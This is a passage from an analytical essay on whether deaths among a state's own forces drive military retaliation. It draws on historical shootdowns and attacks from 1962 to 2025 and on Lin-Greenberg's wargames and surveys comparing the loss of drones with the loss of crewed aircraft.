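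Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, acted as go-between. On the night of 23 June, Erdoğan's spokesman İbrahim Kalın worked on a new draft with Russian translators and Kazakh diplomats, and they settled on the Russian word *izvinite*. Yetkin considers it stronger than "sorry" and weaker than an apology. Kalın then flew to Tashkent, where Putin was at a summit. Putin accepted the text, though he found it "a tad closer to the Turkish position".

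On 27 June the Kremlin announced that Erdoğan had apologised for the pilot's death. In RFE/RL's *Erdogan Expresses Regret Over Russian Pilot's Death* (2016), however, Kalın quotes the letter as offering condolences and saying "Excuse us" to the pilot's family, which stopped short of an apology for shooting down the plane. Meduza's *Turkey tries to make peace with Russia. What we know so far* (2016) pointed out that people interpreted the letter differently because neither government had published it. Putin could tell Russians that he had the apology he had demanded, while Erdoğan could tell Turks that he had not apologised for defending the border.

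Peshkov's death had made the quarrel worse, but it also gave the two governments a way to end it. Erdoğan could express sorrow to Peshkov's family without admitting that Turkey had been wrong to fire on the bomber. This was easier because Turkish forces had not shot the pilot himself. In the passages TASS quoted, which do not mention Pozynich, Erdoğan wrote that Turkey had taken risks to recover the body from the Syrian opposition and was investigating a Turkish citizen in connection with the killing.

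In *Turkey's Relations with Russia after the Failed Coup*, Coskun treats the coup attempt of 15 July 2016 as the decisive turning point. The letter had reached Putin three weeks earlier, so the coup attempt cannot have started the reconciliation, but it probably sped it up. Putin telephoned Erdoğan in solidarity before any NATO leader did. On 9 August, Erdoğan met Putin in St Petersburg on his first trip abroad since the coup attempt.

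## The wider record: deaths without reprisals and reprisals without deaths

Russia's restraint towards Turkey in 2015 had a precedent. In April 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people, and the United States did not retaliate with force. In April 1988, by contrast, an Iranian mine blew a hole in an American frigate without killing anyone, and the US Navy sank Iranian warships four days later.

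The table lists both with eleven other attacks, all on military forces. They are well documented publicly and useful for comparison, but they are not a random sample, so the totals are a poor guide to how often states retaliate in general.

| Date | Attack | Own deaths | Response | Were the two sides already fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | American U-2 spy plane shot down over Cuba | 1 | No strike, though the president had approved one in advance | No, but a naval blockade was in force |
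| November 1964 | American drone shot down over China | 0 | None | No |
| January 1968 | North Korea seizes the spy ship USS Pueblo | 1, with 82 captured | Show of force, then talks | Clashes on the Korean border |
| April 1969 | North Korea shoots down an American EC-121 | 31 | Show of force | Clashes on the Korean border |
| May 1987 | Iraqi jet hits the frigate USS Stark | 37 | Protest | No |
| April 1988 | Iranian mine damages the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts | 0, with 10 injured | Attacks on oil platforms and warships | Yes, on and off |
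| February 2018 | Syria shoots down an Israeli F-16 | 0 | Airstrikes on air defences | Yes |
| December 2019 | Militia rockets hit the K-1 base in Iraq | 1 | Airstrikes on five militia sites | Rocket attacks, but no American strikes |
| January 2020 | Iranian missiles hit al-Asad air base in Iraq | 0, with more than 100 brain injuries | Sanctions | Yes |
| March 2023 | Russian jet collides with an American MQ-9 drone | 0 | Protest | No |
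| October 2023 to January 2024 | More than 150 militia attacks on American bases | 0 from enemy fire | Several limited strikes | Yes |
| January 2024 | Militia drone hits Tower 22 in Jordan | 3 | Airstrikes on more than 85 targets | Yes |
| June 2025 | Iranian missiles fired at Al Udeid air base in Qatar | 0 | None | Yes |

### Thirty-one deaths and no strike

The EC-121 was a converted airliner that the US Navy had filled with listening equipment. On 15 April 1969, one left Japan to patrol off North Korea's east coast, under orders to stay at least 50 nautical miles offshore. Two North Korean MiG-21 fighters intercepted it, and at least one fired. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The EC-121 “Deep Sea 129” Shootdown*, the plane went down about 80 nautical miles (150 kilometres) from land. A normal crew was 10 to 15 people, but this flight carried 31 because it included trainees.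 North Korea therefore killed at least twice as many people as it could have expected to, so the death toll is weak evidence of what it intended.

President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, leaned towards retaliating. Lin-Greenberg found that three days after the shootdown, the president's staff had prepared a speech announcing an air attack on a single North Korean airfield. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's military assistant, thought the case for force was stronger than it had been over the Pueblo a year earlier, when North Korea held 82 sailors and Washington therefore had a reason not to retaliate. The EC-121's crew were dead, and Haig wrote that "similar inhibitions are not available".

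Vietnam was the main reason the United States did not strike North Korea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff calculated that American forces in Korea could sustain only 28 days of ground combat, and that any further supplies would have to come from those meant for Vietnam. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said he would hit a North Korean ship or aircraft "in a minute" if there was a way to do it, but he worried about what would follow. The secretary of state, the head of the CIA and the ambassador in Seoul also opposed a strike. Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. The Naval History and Heritage Command also notes that the United States was losing more than 500 servicemen a month in Vietnam at the time, so 31 deaths may have seemed less exceptional than in peacetime.

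Nixon sent four aircraft carriers into the Sea of Japan for a week of exercises and resumed the reconnaissance flights. He promised that North Korea would "never get away with it again", a promise that the Navy's historians dismiss as "mostly meaningless".

Public opinion may have helped to prevent the strike. Morton Halperin, who then worked for Kissinger, told KPBS (2010) that many in Congress took Nixon's first press conference to mean he would not retaliate, and praised him for it. By Halperin's account, Nixon decided against a military response only afterwards. This is one man's memory four decades later, but it conflicts with the idea that deaths force an elected leader to retaliate.

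*How Do You Solve A Problem Like Korea?* (Wampler, 2010) contains the Pentagon's plans from the months that followed. The planners found no limited strike that offered any assurance that North Korea would not hit back. Kissinger concluded that next time Nixon would either do nothing or choose something near the "extreme end" of the list, which by then included nuclear attacks on military targets. In the earlier worked example, a government could always bomb an empty radar site with little risk. Against North Korea even a small raid risked a large war, so C was high whatever the target, and 31 deaths did not outweigh it.

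Deaths again led to no armed reprisal in August 1976, when North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes and clubs during a dispute over trimming a tree in the demilitarised zone. The United States sent in more than 100 troops to cut the tree down while B-52 bombers flew to the south, but its forces fired at no one.

### No deaths and a naval battle

The USS Samuel B. Roberts hit a mine in the Persian Gulf on 14 April 1988. The explosion broke the keel, flooded the engine room and injured ten sailors, and the crew barely kept the ship afloat. Navy divers found other mines nearby whose serial numbers matched a batch from an Iranian vessel that American forces had caught laying mines the previous September.

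Four days later the United States attacked two Iranian oil platforms, after warning the people on them to leave. The plan also called for sinking an Iranian warship, preferably the frigate Sabalan. By evening the Americans had sunk a missile boat and another frigate, the Sahand, and crippled the Sabalan. The International Court of Justice later counted both frigates as destroyed, but Iran towed the Sabalan home and repaired it. Dozens of Iranians died. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called off a further attack on the Sabalan because he thought there had been enough bloodshed. Two American marines also died when their helicopter crashed, so more Americans died in the reprisal than in the mine explosion.

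The mine could easily have killed many of the roughly 200 people on board. It also threatened every tanker the Navy was escorting through the Gulf, which gave Washington a military reason to act regardless of how many people died. Iran, worn out by eight years of war with Iraq, was much less able to retaliate than North Korea had been in 1969.

In May 1987, in the same waters, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq called it a mistake and apologised, and the United States did not retaliate. Washington was leaning towards Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War and had good reason to accept the apology. American deaths alone can't explain why the United States retaliated for the 1988 mine strike, which killed no one, but not for the attack on the Stark. It seems to have cared more about whether the attack was deliberate and which side it wanted to lose the war.

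### From Kirkuk to al-Asad

On 27 December 2019 a rocket attack on the K-1 base near Kirkuk killed Nawres Hamid, an Iraqi-born American who worked there as a contract interpreter. Militias had been firing rockets all autumn at bases that housed Americans, and Washington had responded with warnings. Two days after Hamid's death, American jets bombed five sites in Iraq and Syria belonging to Kataib Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed militia Washington held responsible, and killed about 25 fighters. A crowd of the militia's supporters then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, but no Americans died. On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike outside Baghdad airport killed Qassem Soleimani, who ran Iran's network of allied militias.

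The first of these steps is the closest match in the record to Pompeo's threshold of one death. Hamid's death is a much weaker explanation for the killing of Soleimani. In its statement, the Pentagon mentioned the Kirkuk attack, but it also blamed Soleimani for the attack on the embassy and said he was planning to kill more Americans.

Iran responded on 8 January by firing more than a dozen ballistic missiles, most of them at al-Asad, a large base in western Iraq. It had warned the Iraqi government shortly beforehand, and American intelligence had also expected the attack, so people on the base had left or taken shelter, and no one died. Trump said the next morning that no Americans had been harmed, and he announced sanctions but no strike.

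The Pentagon later counted more than 100 traumatic brain injuries from the attack on al-Asad. Trump had decided not to retaliate before it disclosed any of them, so he did not knowingly leave a hundred injuries unanswered at that point. But when he heard about them, he called them headaches and took no further action, as one would expect if the threshold were based on deaths rather than all casualties.

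Hajizadeh, the commander who claimed to have spared the American P-8 in 2019, said Iran was not trying to kill anyone. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, believed it was. General Kenneth McKenzie, who ran American operations in the region, later estimated that 100 to 150 Americans might have died if they had stayed where they were. He told CBS that a plan to retaliate was ready in case Americans died. A general cannot know what the president would have ordered, but a plan that depended on American deaths is better evidence for the casualty threshold than the fact that Trump did not strike.

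Iran's intention was clearer in June 2025. The day after the United States dropped 14 very large bombs on Iranian nuclear sites, Iran gave notice and then fired missiles at Al Udeid, the biggest American base in the Middle East. The Americans had already moved out most of their people and aircraft, leaving a small crew to operate the air defences. Trump put the number of missiles at 14, although Qatar counted 19. Iran said it had matched the number of American bombs, which Schelling would have recognised as a reply in kind. One missile got through and hit a communications dome. Trump thanked Iran for the early notice "which made it possible for no lives to be lost", and announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel within hours.

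In both cases Iran signalled that it wanted to stop and nobody died, so it is hard to tell whether the signal or the absence of deaths persuaded Trump to hold back. By June 2025 he also had little left to gain, since he had already bombed the targets he cared about. The two attacks do show that Iran's leaders thought American deaths would matter, because they gave up surprise, and with it much of the military value of their missiles, to make deaths less likely.

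### Before and after Tower 22

Militias backed by Iran began a new campaign against American bases in Iraq and Syria on 17 October 2023, during the war in Gaza. By late January they had attacked more than 150 times, mostly with drones and rockets. They injured dozens of people but killed none. (A contractor at al-Asad had a fatal heart attack while sheltering during a false alarm.)

The United States bombed militia or Iranian-linked sites fewer than a dozen times in those months, so well under a tenth of the attacks led to an airstrike. Injuries seem to have made an airstrike more likely. The first strikes, on two sites in eastern Syria on 26 October, followed attacks that left 21 Americans with minor injuries. On 25 December a drone critically wounded a soldier at Erbil in northern Iraq, and American aircraft hit three sites within hours.

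On 28 January 2024 a drone got past the defences at Tower 22, a small outpost in Jordan near the Syrian border, and struck the living quarters early in the morning. It killed three army reservists and injured more than 40 other people. Five days later American aircraft, including B-1 bombers flown from the United States, hit more than 85 targets at seven locations in Iraq and Syria. On 7 February a drone strike in Baghdad killed a Kataib Hezbollah commander.

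This is the best natural comparison in the record. The president, the militias and the background war were the same in December as in February, and the attackers had been sending similar drones at similar bases for three months. Whether a drone killed anyone depended largely on whether the defenders stopped it and where it came down, so the deaths were close to a matter of luck. After the deaths, the reprisal grew from two or three sites to seven.

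The comparison is imperfect because the Tower 22 attack came at the end of a long series, and President Joe Biden may have been losing patience anyway. He had ordered strikes on three more militia sites only days before. But a gradual loss of patience would probably have led to a smaller increase in force.

Even then Biden did not bomb Iran, which his officials blamed for arming the militias, and the five-day wait gave Iranian officers in Iraq and Syria time to leave. Three deaths were enough for a heavy attack on Iran's partners but not on Iran, much as Russia had bombed Turkmen rebels rather than Turkey in 2015. Kataib Hezbollah evidently understood that it had gone too far, and on 30 January, before the first bombs fell, it announced that it was suspending its attacks on American forces.

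### Spy planes, drones and prisoners

The loss of an American MQ-9 over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023 was a minor incident by comparison. Two Russian fighters intercepted the drone in international airspace and dumped fuel on it. The US military said one of them then struck its propeller, and its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. Washington summoned the Russian ambassador, published the drone's video and continued its flights. American officials thought the harassment was deliberate but the collision probably was not, and Washington did not want a fight with a nuclear power that was already at war in Ukraine. If the aircraft had carried a crew, the dispute might have been worse but still not have led to a strike. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 in 2001, the EP-3 made an emergency landing in China with 24 people aboard, and the two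 countries settled the dispute over their return by diplomacy after ten days.

Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* tests his theory on two longer histories, American reconnaissance in the Cold War and Israeli operations between its major wars. His dissertation covers both in more detail. American drones began flying over China in 1964, and by the end of April 1965 China claimed to have shot down five. American officials had decided in advance neither to deny nor to acknowledge a loss. Lin-Greenberg quotes a colonel at Air Force headquarters, who said they would "just reply, 'no comment' and sweat it out."

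Shootdowns of crewed aircraft drew more attention than shootdowns of drones, but not much more force. Communist states shot down at least seven American reconnaissance aircraft between 1950 and 1960, with the loss of 76 people. The United States protested, and after two of the incidents it tried to take the Soviet Union to the International Court of Justice. None of the Cold War shootdowns that Lin-Greenberg examines at length led to an American strike. His evidence from this period therefore suggests that shootdowns of crewed aircraft are more likely than shootdowns of drones to draw a protest or a show of force. It gives less support to the idea that they are more likely to draw bombing.

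The death that came closest to triggering a reprisal without doing so occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. On 23 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy approved an immediate attack on the responsible missile site if anyone shot down a U-2. Four days later a missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to go ahead with the attack. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force and usually a hawk, said, "We have little to gain and a lot to lose." Kennedy waited, and the next day the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles.

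Officials talked differently about drones. In May 1964 John McCone, the head of the CIA, told the National Security Council that losing a drone over Cuba "would not create an incident exactly paralleling" the loss of a U-2. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, pointed to the moral hazard of restraint, replying that Castro would "undoubtedly" attack drones if he knew about them. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, anticipated Lin-Greenberg's exception for repeated losses. He thought the United States could tolerate losses for some weeks but would have to respond if the Cubans "knocked out drone after drone".

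These records also help to judge Lin-Greenberg's claim that the 1960 summit would probably have survived if Gary Powers's U-2 had been a drone. Between 1962 and 1965 China shot down four U-2s that the United States had supplied to Taiwan, all flown by Taiwanese pilots. Washington could evidently ignore the loss of a U-2 when no American was aboard, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that the arrangement had kept the losses from having the political impact of the Powers affair.

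The counterfactual also depends on Moscow ignoring the intrusion, and that part is weaker. China publicized the drones it shot down and gave medals to the crews responsible. Nixon's advisers later feared that an incident over China could wreck his opening to Beijing, as Powers's flight had wrecked the summit. In September 1971 Nixon stopped all reconnaissance flights over the country, including those by drones, which suggests that drones could also harm diplomacy.

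A surviving crew can also cause escalation that a dead crew or a lost drone would not, because someone has to rescue them. In February 1968 Chinese fighters shot down a US Navy aircraft that had strayed near the island of Hainan. The Navy proposed sending a rescue helicopter with fighter cover. McNamara put the chance that this would lead to a conflict with China at better than even, perhaps 60 percent. Johnson settled for a search by an aircraft that stayed just outside Chinese airspace.

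The main comparison in the Israeli evidence is between the loss of a crewed jet and the reported loss of a drone. In February 2018 Syria shot down an Israeli F-16, whose two crew members ejected and survived. Israel responded with airstrikes that Lin-Greenberg writes reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences. The newspaper article he cites has "nearly half" in its headline and describes this as what Israel believed. When Sudan said in 2015 that it had shot down an Israeli drone, Israel did not visibly respond. A retired Israeli general told Lin-Greenberg that after losing a drone "there is no need to respond if you don't want to."

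The two incidents are not well matched. The F-16 was returning from a raid on an Iranian drone base in Syria, so the fighting had started before Syria fired. Syria's missiles also threatened every later Israeli raid, which gave Israel a reason to destroy them whatever had happened to the crew. An Israeli defence source denied that Israel had lost a drone over Sudan, and according to some reports, Sudanese officials were unsure whose drone it was. The general's remark is better evidence than the incident, because it describes how officers think about such losses generally.

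Israeli officers also told Lin-Greenberg that a prisoner is worse than a death. "When someone is killed there is a funeral, but then people move on," said one retired general, whereas a captive stays in the news for years. After militants captured the navigator Ron Arad in Lebanon in 1986, Israel searched for him for decades, sent in commandos and lost more people in the search. In Haig's memo of 1969, by contrast, live captives were a reason to hold back. Both views may be right, because captives make it dangerous to bomb the country that holds them but also give a government a reason to launch raids and apply pressure in ways it would not for the dead.

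### The three versions of the claim

Deaths among a state's own people are neither sufficient nor necessary for a military response. The 31 deaths on the EC-121 and the 37 on the Stark did not lead to one. Yet the United States attacked Iran's navy over a mine that killed nobody, and its aircraft struck militias for three months before anyone died at Tower 22. Israel bombed Syria over a lost jet whose crew survived.

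The narrower rule from the Apache case, that states use force only if people were present during the attack, fits these cases better. People were aboard the frigate and the F-16 and on the bases in Iraq and Syria. Neither of the attacks on drones in the table led to a strike. The closest thing to an exception is still the loss of the MQ-1 in May 2026, though there are doubts about whether it was the real reason for the American strikes.

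The modest claim, that deaths raise the odds of retaliation, fits the table only when the attackers are separated. Overall, the attacked state used force in two of the six rows where someone died and in three of the seven where no one did. But most of the deadly attacks came from states that Washington was afraid to bomb or, in Iraq's case, did not want to bomb.

| Attacker | Force used when someone died | Force used when no one died |
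|---|---|---|
| Iran, Iranian-backed militias or Syria | 2 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| All others | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Total | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 |

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Here it arises because cases involving strong rivals bias the comparison. A state that never dares to strike the Soviet Union or North Korea will look indifferent to its own dead, even though it is weighing those deaths against a much greater harm. Dan Sneider, a Korea specialist at Stanford, told KPBS that the danger of a wide war "tends to trump" whatever a president hopes to gain from punishing North Korea.

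Thirteen hand-picked rows are weak evidence, and one of them covers more than 150 attacks. If those attacks were counted separately, the share of non-lethal attacks by Iran, its militias and Syria that led to force would fall from three in five to less than one in ten, and deaths would look far more important. The comparison before and after Tower 22 does not depend on how attacks are counted, and it also suggests that deaths matter, so the modest claim still holds. Lin-Greenberg describes his own predictions as "probabilistic rather than deterministic" in a passage quoted by MIT News.

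Whether the two sides were already fighting predicts the response at least as well as deaths do. The attacked state used force in four of the six rows where the two sides were clearly already fighting, in one of the three where there had been only clashes or rocket fire, and in none of the other four. The contrast between the 2019 and 2026 drone cases fits this pattern.

### What the record leaves out

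Governments have hidden many of the cases that would test the claim best. Israel reportedly lost at least two American-made drones over Egypt in the early 1970s and published nothing about them. The United States also had reason to keep quiet about the loss of crewed aircraft that had entered Soviet or Chinese airspace, since a reprisal would have drawn attention to the violation. But families notice when a crew goes missing, so the public record probably omits more drone losses than crewed aircraft losses.

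The record can also miss secret reprisals. After the EC-121 attack in 1969, Haig suggested that Nixon could have a submarine ambush a North Korean target if he would not bomb an airfield. If Nixon had agreed and the operation had stayed secret, historians would list the attack as one that brought only a show of force.

The archives only partly support the objection that governments send drones where less is at stake. Over Cuba, where the intelligence mattered most, officials twice preferred the U-2 to drones, partly because drones photographed too little ground. But elsewhere they chose drones because the mission was dangerous, not because less was at stake. In 1976, after the axe killings, commanders put drones on alert to photograph North Korean positions because they thought it too risky to send crewed jets below the clouds. Schleusener, discussing *The Remote Revolution*, notes that both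 superpowers used remote reconnaissance for missions they could hardly have justified politically with a crew.

A memo from October 1969 offers the closest comparison of drones and crewed aircraft on the same mission. Kissinger asked Nixon to choose among two kinds of drone and two crewed spy planes for flights over southern China. He reported that one of the drones, the Firebee, was about as likely to survive an attack as the crewed U-2. The surviving copy has ticks, probably Nixon's, beside only the two drones. As the mission was the same and the risk of a shootdown about equal, he seems to have preferred the drones because he could ignore their loss.

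The historical studies in *The Remote Revolution* also stop in May 2022, as Alnajar complains, and they examine each incident separately. Most of the losses they cover happened in peacetime or in a crisis, when a government could treat each drone loss as a separate event. The studies are a weaker guide to a war like that of 2026, in which the losses came one after another.

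## Wargames and survey experiments: the same attack with and without a crew

Even Turkey's two shootdowns in 2015 differed in more than whether anyone was aboard. An experimenter can remove the other differences and randomly assign people to read about the loss of either a drone or a crewed aircraft. A large difference in their answers then most likely comes from the change of aircraft.

### Seven teams and one missile

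For *Game of Drones* (2019), Lin-Greenberg held wargames at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Labs in the autumn of 2017. He recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations, and assigned them at random to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. Afterwards, note-takers asked every team the same questions.

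The crisis involved two invented countries, because officers discussing real ones might have given away secrets. Dakastan, an American ally with a US air base, was in dispute with its neighbour Katunia over a border region. Forces backed by Katunia had been attacking Dakastan. Katunia then shot down an American reconnaissance plane in Dakastan's airspace with a surface-to-air missile, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams read that the plane was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12 and that its crew of four had died.

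None of the four drone teams proposed a strike. One moved future flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted to condemn Katunia at the United Nations, threaten sanctions, send fighters to escort later drones and threaten force if Katunia fired again. A third proposed a formal protest, a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight. The fourth planned a show of force near the border.

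These plans look realistic. Iran reportedly tried to shoot down a Predator over the Gulf in 2012, and Lin-Greenberg told Military Times that Washington responded by sending "nasty diplomatic notes" and having F-22 fighters escort its Predators. Players who remembered the incident may have copied the US response.

All three teams that lost a crew planned to use force. One chose to bomb Katunian military hangars. Another chose to strike a single missile site from inside Dakastan's airspace. The third planned to attack any Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two of the teams also sent troops into Katunia to bring the bodies home, knowing this would violate international law. The other team asked Katunia for the bodies through diplomats, partly because it assumed Katunia had already removed them.

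### How much seven teams can show

If the type of aircraft made no difference, the same three of the seven teams would have proposed force whichever scenario they read. Lin-Greenberg could have given the crewed aircraft to any three teams, which makes (7 × 6 × 5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 35 possible assignments. Only one of these gives it to exactly the three teams that proposed force, so the chance of the split he observed would be 1 in 35, or just under 3 percent. Researchers often treat a result with a chance below 5 percent as unlikely to be luck.

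Lin-Greenberg does not draw statistical inferences from the games. He counts each game as one observation because each team's players decide together, and he writes that a researcher would ideally run hundreds of games to rule out chance and the quirks of particular players. With three or four teams on each side, one forceful player could change the result.

His caution is sensible, because the 1 in 35 figure depends on how one team is classified. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, the team that wanted to recover the bodies held off on punitive strikes and planned to attack only whatever obstructed the recovery. If that doesn't count as retaliation, two teams retaliated instead of three, and the chance that both would be crewed-aircraft teams rises to 3 in 21, or 1 in 7.

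One of the drone teams also agreed at first to destroy the missile site, then backed down to a show of force for fear of escalation. If it had kept to its first plan, the result would no longer look convincing. Four teams would have used force, and the chance that four teams picked at random would include all three crewed-aircraft teams is 4 in 35, about 1 in 9.

The split is also weak evidence about the size of the effect. Even if half of all teams that lost a drone would propose a strike, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that four teams in a row held back. The games make it likely that the aircraft mattered, but they can't show that drone losses never lead to strikes.

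The Predator cost a little over 4 million dollars, while the MC-12 cost 17 million. The Predator was also being phased out, and one player joked that Katunia was "helping us out" by speeding up its retirement. A team that lost a new Global Hawk might have taken the loss more seriously. But the crewed-aircraft teams talked about the dead crew and never mentioned money, so price probably doesn't explain why they chose to strike.

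Lin-Greenberg warns that players may take more risks in a wargame than in a real crisis because nobody dies. This makes the drone teams' restraint more significant, since they held back even though bombing Katunia would have had no real consequences for them. It also makes the crewed-aircraft teams' strikes less significant. Presidents have held back after real shootdowns that killed Americans, as Nixon did with North Korea in 1969. The crewed-aircraft teams may have been bolder because the danger was imaginary, or because Katunia frightened them less than North Korea frightened Nixon.

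### Jokes about the drone and worry about looking weak

The teams that lost a drone joked about it. One Army officer asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", and another player suggested sending Katunia a bill. In the teams that lost a crew, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off", and an Air Force officer called recovering the bodies an automatic choice.

Lin-Greenberg went through the notes for the subjects his theory is about. The table counts the teams that raised each one.

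| Subject | Drone teams (of 4) | Crewed-aircraft teams (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Punishing Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Causing unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

The first two rows fit his predictions, but the third does not. He had expected the drone teams to say little about reputation, but their members worried that Katunia would take advantage if they did nothing, and that it might attack a crewed aircraft next. One said that Katunia had "destroyed only material" but that the United States still needed to deter it. Concern about reputation seems to have been enough to rule out ignoring the loss, but not enough to justify a strike.

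The drone teams looked for something in between. One decided to demonstrate that it could control the sky over the border and destroy the missile site, without doing so. A player described the plan as a way to do something while refusing to escalate. An Army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." These teams feared a wider conflict more than they feared looking weak.

In one of the crewed-aircraft teams, whose scenario involved four deaths, a member also warned that any response might take the United States into a war with Katunia. That objection had prevailed after the loss of a drone, but this team rejected it, along with a cyber operations officer's argument for moving forces into position before dropping any weapons. An Air Force aviator wanted to hit the missile site, and an Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of launchers or a command centre. The team settled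 on the single site.

Both groups also considered expected enemy deaths. A fighter pilot in a drone team warned that airstrikes carried a high risk of Katunian casualties, and his team took that as a reason not to strike. The team that chose to bomb hangars had first considered the missile launchers, but worried that they would be hard to find and that hitting them could kill Katunian personnel. Like the drone team, Trump decided against a strike in June 2019, calling it off rather than asking for a less deadly one.

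The evidence for anger is weaker than it appears in the table. No player used a word like "reprisal" or "vengeance", which Lin-Greenberg thinks may be due to their training in the laws of war. He infers anger from their tone and from remarks such as the colonel's. Even after the four deaths, the players mostly discussed how to prevent the next attack.

### A pilot who died, was captured or came home

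The wargames could not separate the effect of the crew's deaths from the effect of Katunia's firing on people. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American military officers. Some read that a rival had shot down a drone. Others read that it had shot down a crewed aircraft and that the pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. Each officer chose one of five responses of increasing strength: no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, officers chose stronger responses for the crewed aircraft than for the drone, even when American forces had rescued the pilot.

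Lin-Greenberg's dissertation gives the detailed answers from an earlier sample of 78 officers and from 1,609 members of the American public. The aircraft were a U-2 and a Global Hawk, both in international airspace. The table combines public respondents who read that the rival was weak with those who read that it was strong. "Any military response" means a show of force or an airstrike.

| What happened | Officers: airstrike | Officers: any military response | Public: airstrike | Public: any military response |
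|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot died | 57% | 81% | 27% | 47% |
| Pilot captured | 26% | 68% | 21% | 50% |
| Pilot rescued | 32% | 53% | 16% | 36% |
| Drone lost | 21% | 37% | 8% | 20% |

Twice as many people wanted an airstrike when the pilot had been rescued as when the aircraft was a drone, although a rule based on a country's own deaths would treat the two cases alike. Support was higher still when the pilot had died. About two-fifths of the gap in support for an airstrike between the drone and the dead pilot came from having someone aboard, and about three-fifths from that person's death. When the question was support for any military response, having someone aboard accounted for the larger part of the gap.

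So the public seems to have cared about both what the attacker was willing to do and what happened. Lin-Greenberg suggests that officers saw firing on a crewed plane as proof that the rival was prepared to kill Americans, and the pilot's survival as luck. The same reasoning would apply to the Apache in 2026. He also suggests that respondents may have assumed a crewed aircraft cost more. This could explain some of the difference, but in their written answers people talked much more about the pilot than about the plane, and one person who had read about the drone wrote "No Blood, No Foul."

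To fit these answers, the earlier inequality would need an extra term for knowingly firing on people. The surveys don't show when that term should apply to a building, because they included no case in which the attacker warned people to leave first. Respondents might see an attack on an evacuated building as similar to shooting down a plane whose pilot is rescued, because people worked there, or to shooting down a drone, because the attacker took care to strike when the building was empty.

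Among the officers, the death itself accounted for most of the difference in support for an airstrike. But each group had only about 20 officers, and just two more wanted an airstrike in the rescued-pilot group than in the drone group (six against four). The larger survey supports the conclusion that officers respond more strongly when someone was aboard, but it reports an average across all five responses. It therefore doesn't establish that a rescued pilot makes officers much more willing to bomb, rather than to protest more loudly or move ships.

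A fifth of the officers would have bombed the missile site over a drone, although none of the drone teams in the wargames did. One lieutenant colonel wrote that whether the aircraft had a pilot "should be immaterial to the policy response". Discussion may restrain people who think this way. The team that first agreed to destroy the missile site and then changed its mind is slight evidence that it does. In a real crisis, however, the president might be one of those people.

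Even after the pilot died, nearly three-quarters of the public did not want an airstrike, and many preferred sanctions or a protest. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single death forces an elected leader to strike.

When a pilot was captured rather than killed, fewer members of the public chose an airstrike and more chose a show of force. One officer chose sanctions because the aim was to get the prisoner back, and an attack probably wouldn't do that. Haig had reasoned in much the same way about the crew of the Pueblo.

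The rival's strength had only a modest effect on the public's answers. After a pilot's death, 30 percent wanted to bomb a weak country and 23 percent a strong one. Fear of a strong enemy mattered more in the historical cases, probably because a real threat such as North Korean artillery is much more frightening than the phrase "strong regional power" in a questionnaire.

### Shooting down the next plane

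*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports a 2016 survey by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Respondents imagined that their country or a close ally had sent aircraft into a disputed territory, and that the other side had shot one down. The military now proposed to shoot down the next military plane the rival sent there, crewed or not. Among 259 Americans, 23 percent approved if the lost aircraft was a drone and 64 percent if it was crewed.

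A gap of 41 points is very large for such a small change in wording. The question did not mention what happened to the crew, so respondents had to guess, and many probably assumed that it had died. The gap therefore reflects both the presence of a crew and the fear that it was dead.

The proposed reprisal, shooting down a plane with a pilot in it, could also kill someone. Some of the 77 percent who did not approve may have objected to killing a pilot over a drone, but might have agreed to shoot down another drone. CNAS did not offer that choice, so the 23 percent figure could understate how many Americans wanted some kind of forceful response.

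CNAS also recruited 656 people through email, the web and social media. Nearly half had served in the military, and nearly half had worked with drones. Their answers about escalation were very close to those of the American public, which makes it less likely that the gap comes from ignorance about drones. However, people who volunteer for a survey about drones may have unusual views about them.

Across all its respondents, CNAS found that those with military service were more willing than others to escalate over a drone, but no more willing to escalate over a crewed aircraft. This suggests that soldiers see less difference between the two than civilians do. In Lin-Greenberg's surveys, officers were also readier than the public to respond militarily to the loss of a drone, but unlike the CNAS respondents with military service, they were much readier to respond to a pilot's death too. Both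 sets of results suggest that a government run by former officers would be somewhat less inclined to ignore a lost drone.

### Readiness to attack a drone

CNAS also asked about the reverse case, in which the rival sent its own aircraft into the disputed territory. In the American sample, 72 percent would shoot down a drone but only 45 percent would shoot down a crewed aircraft, a gap consistent with moral hazard.

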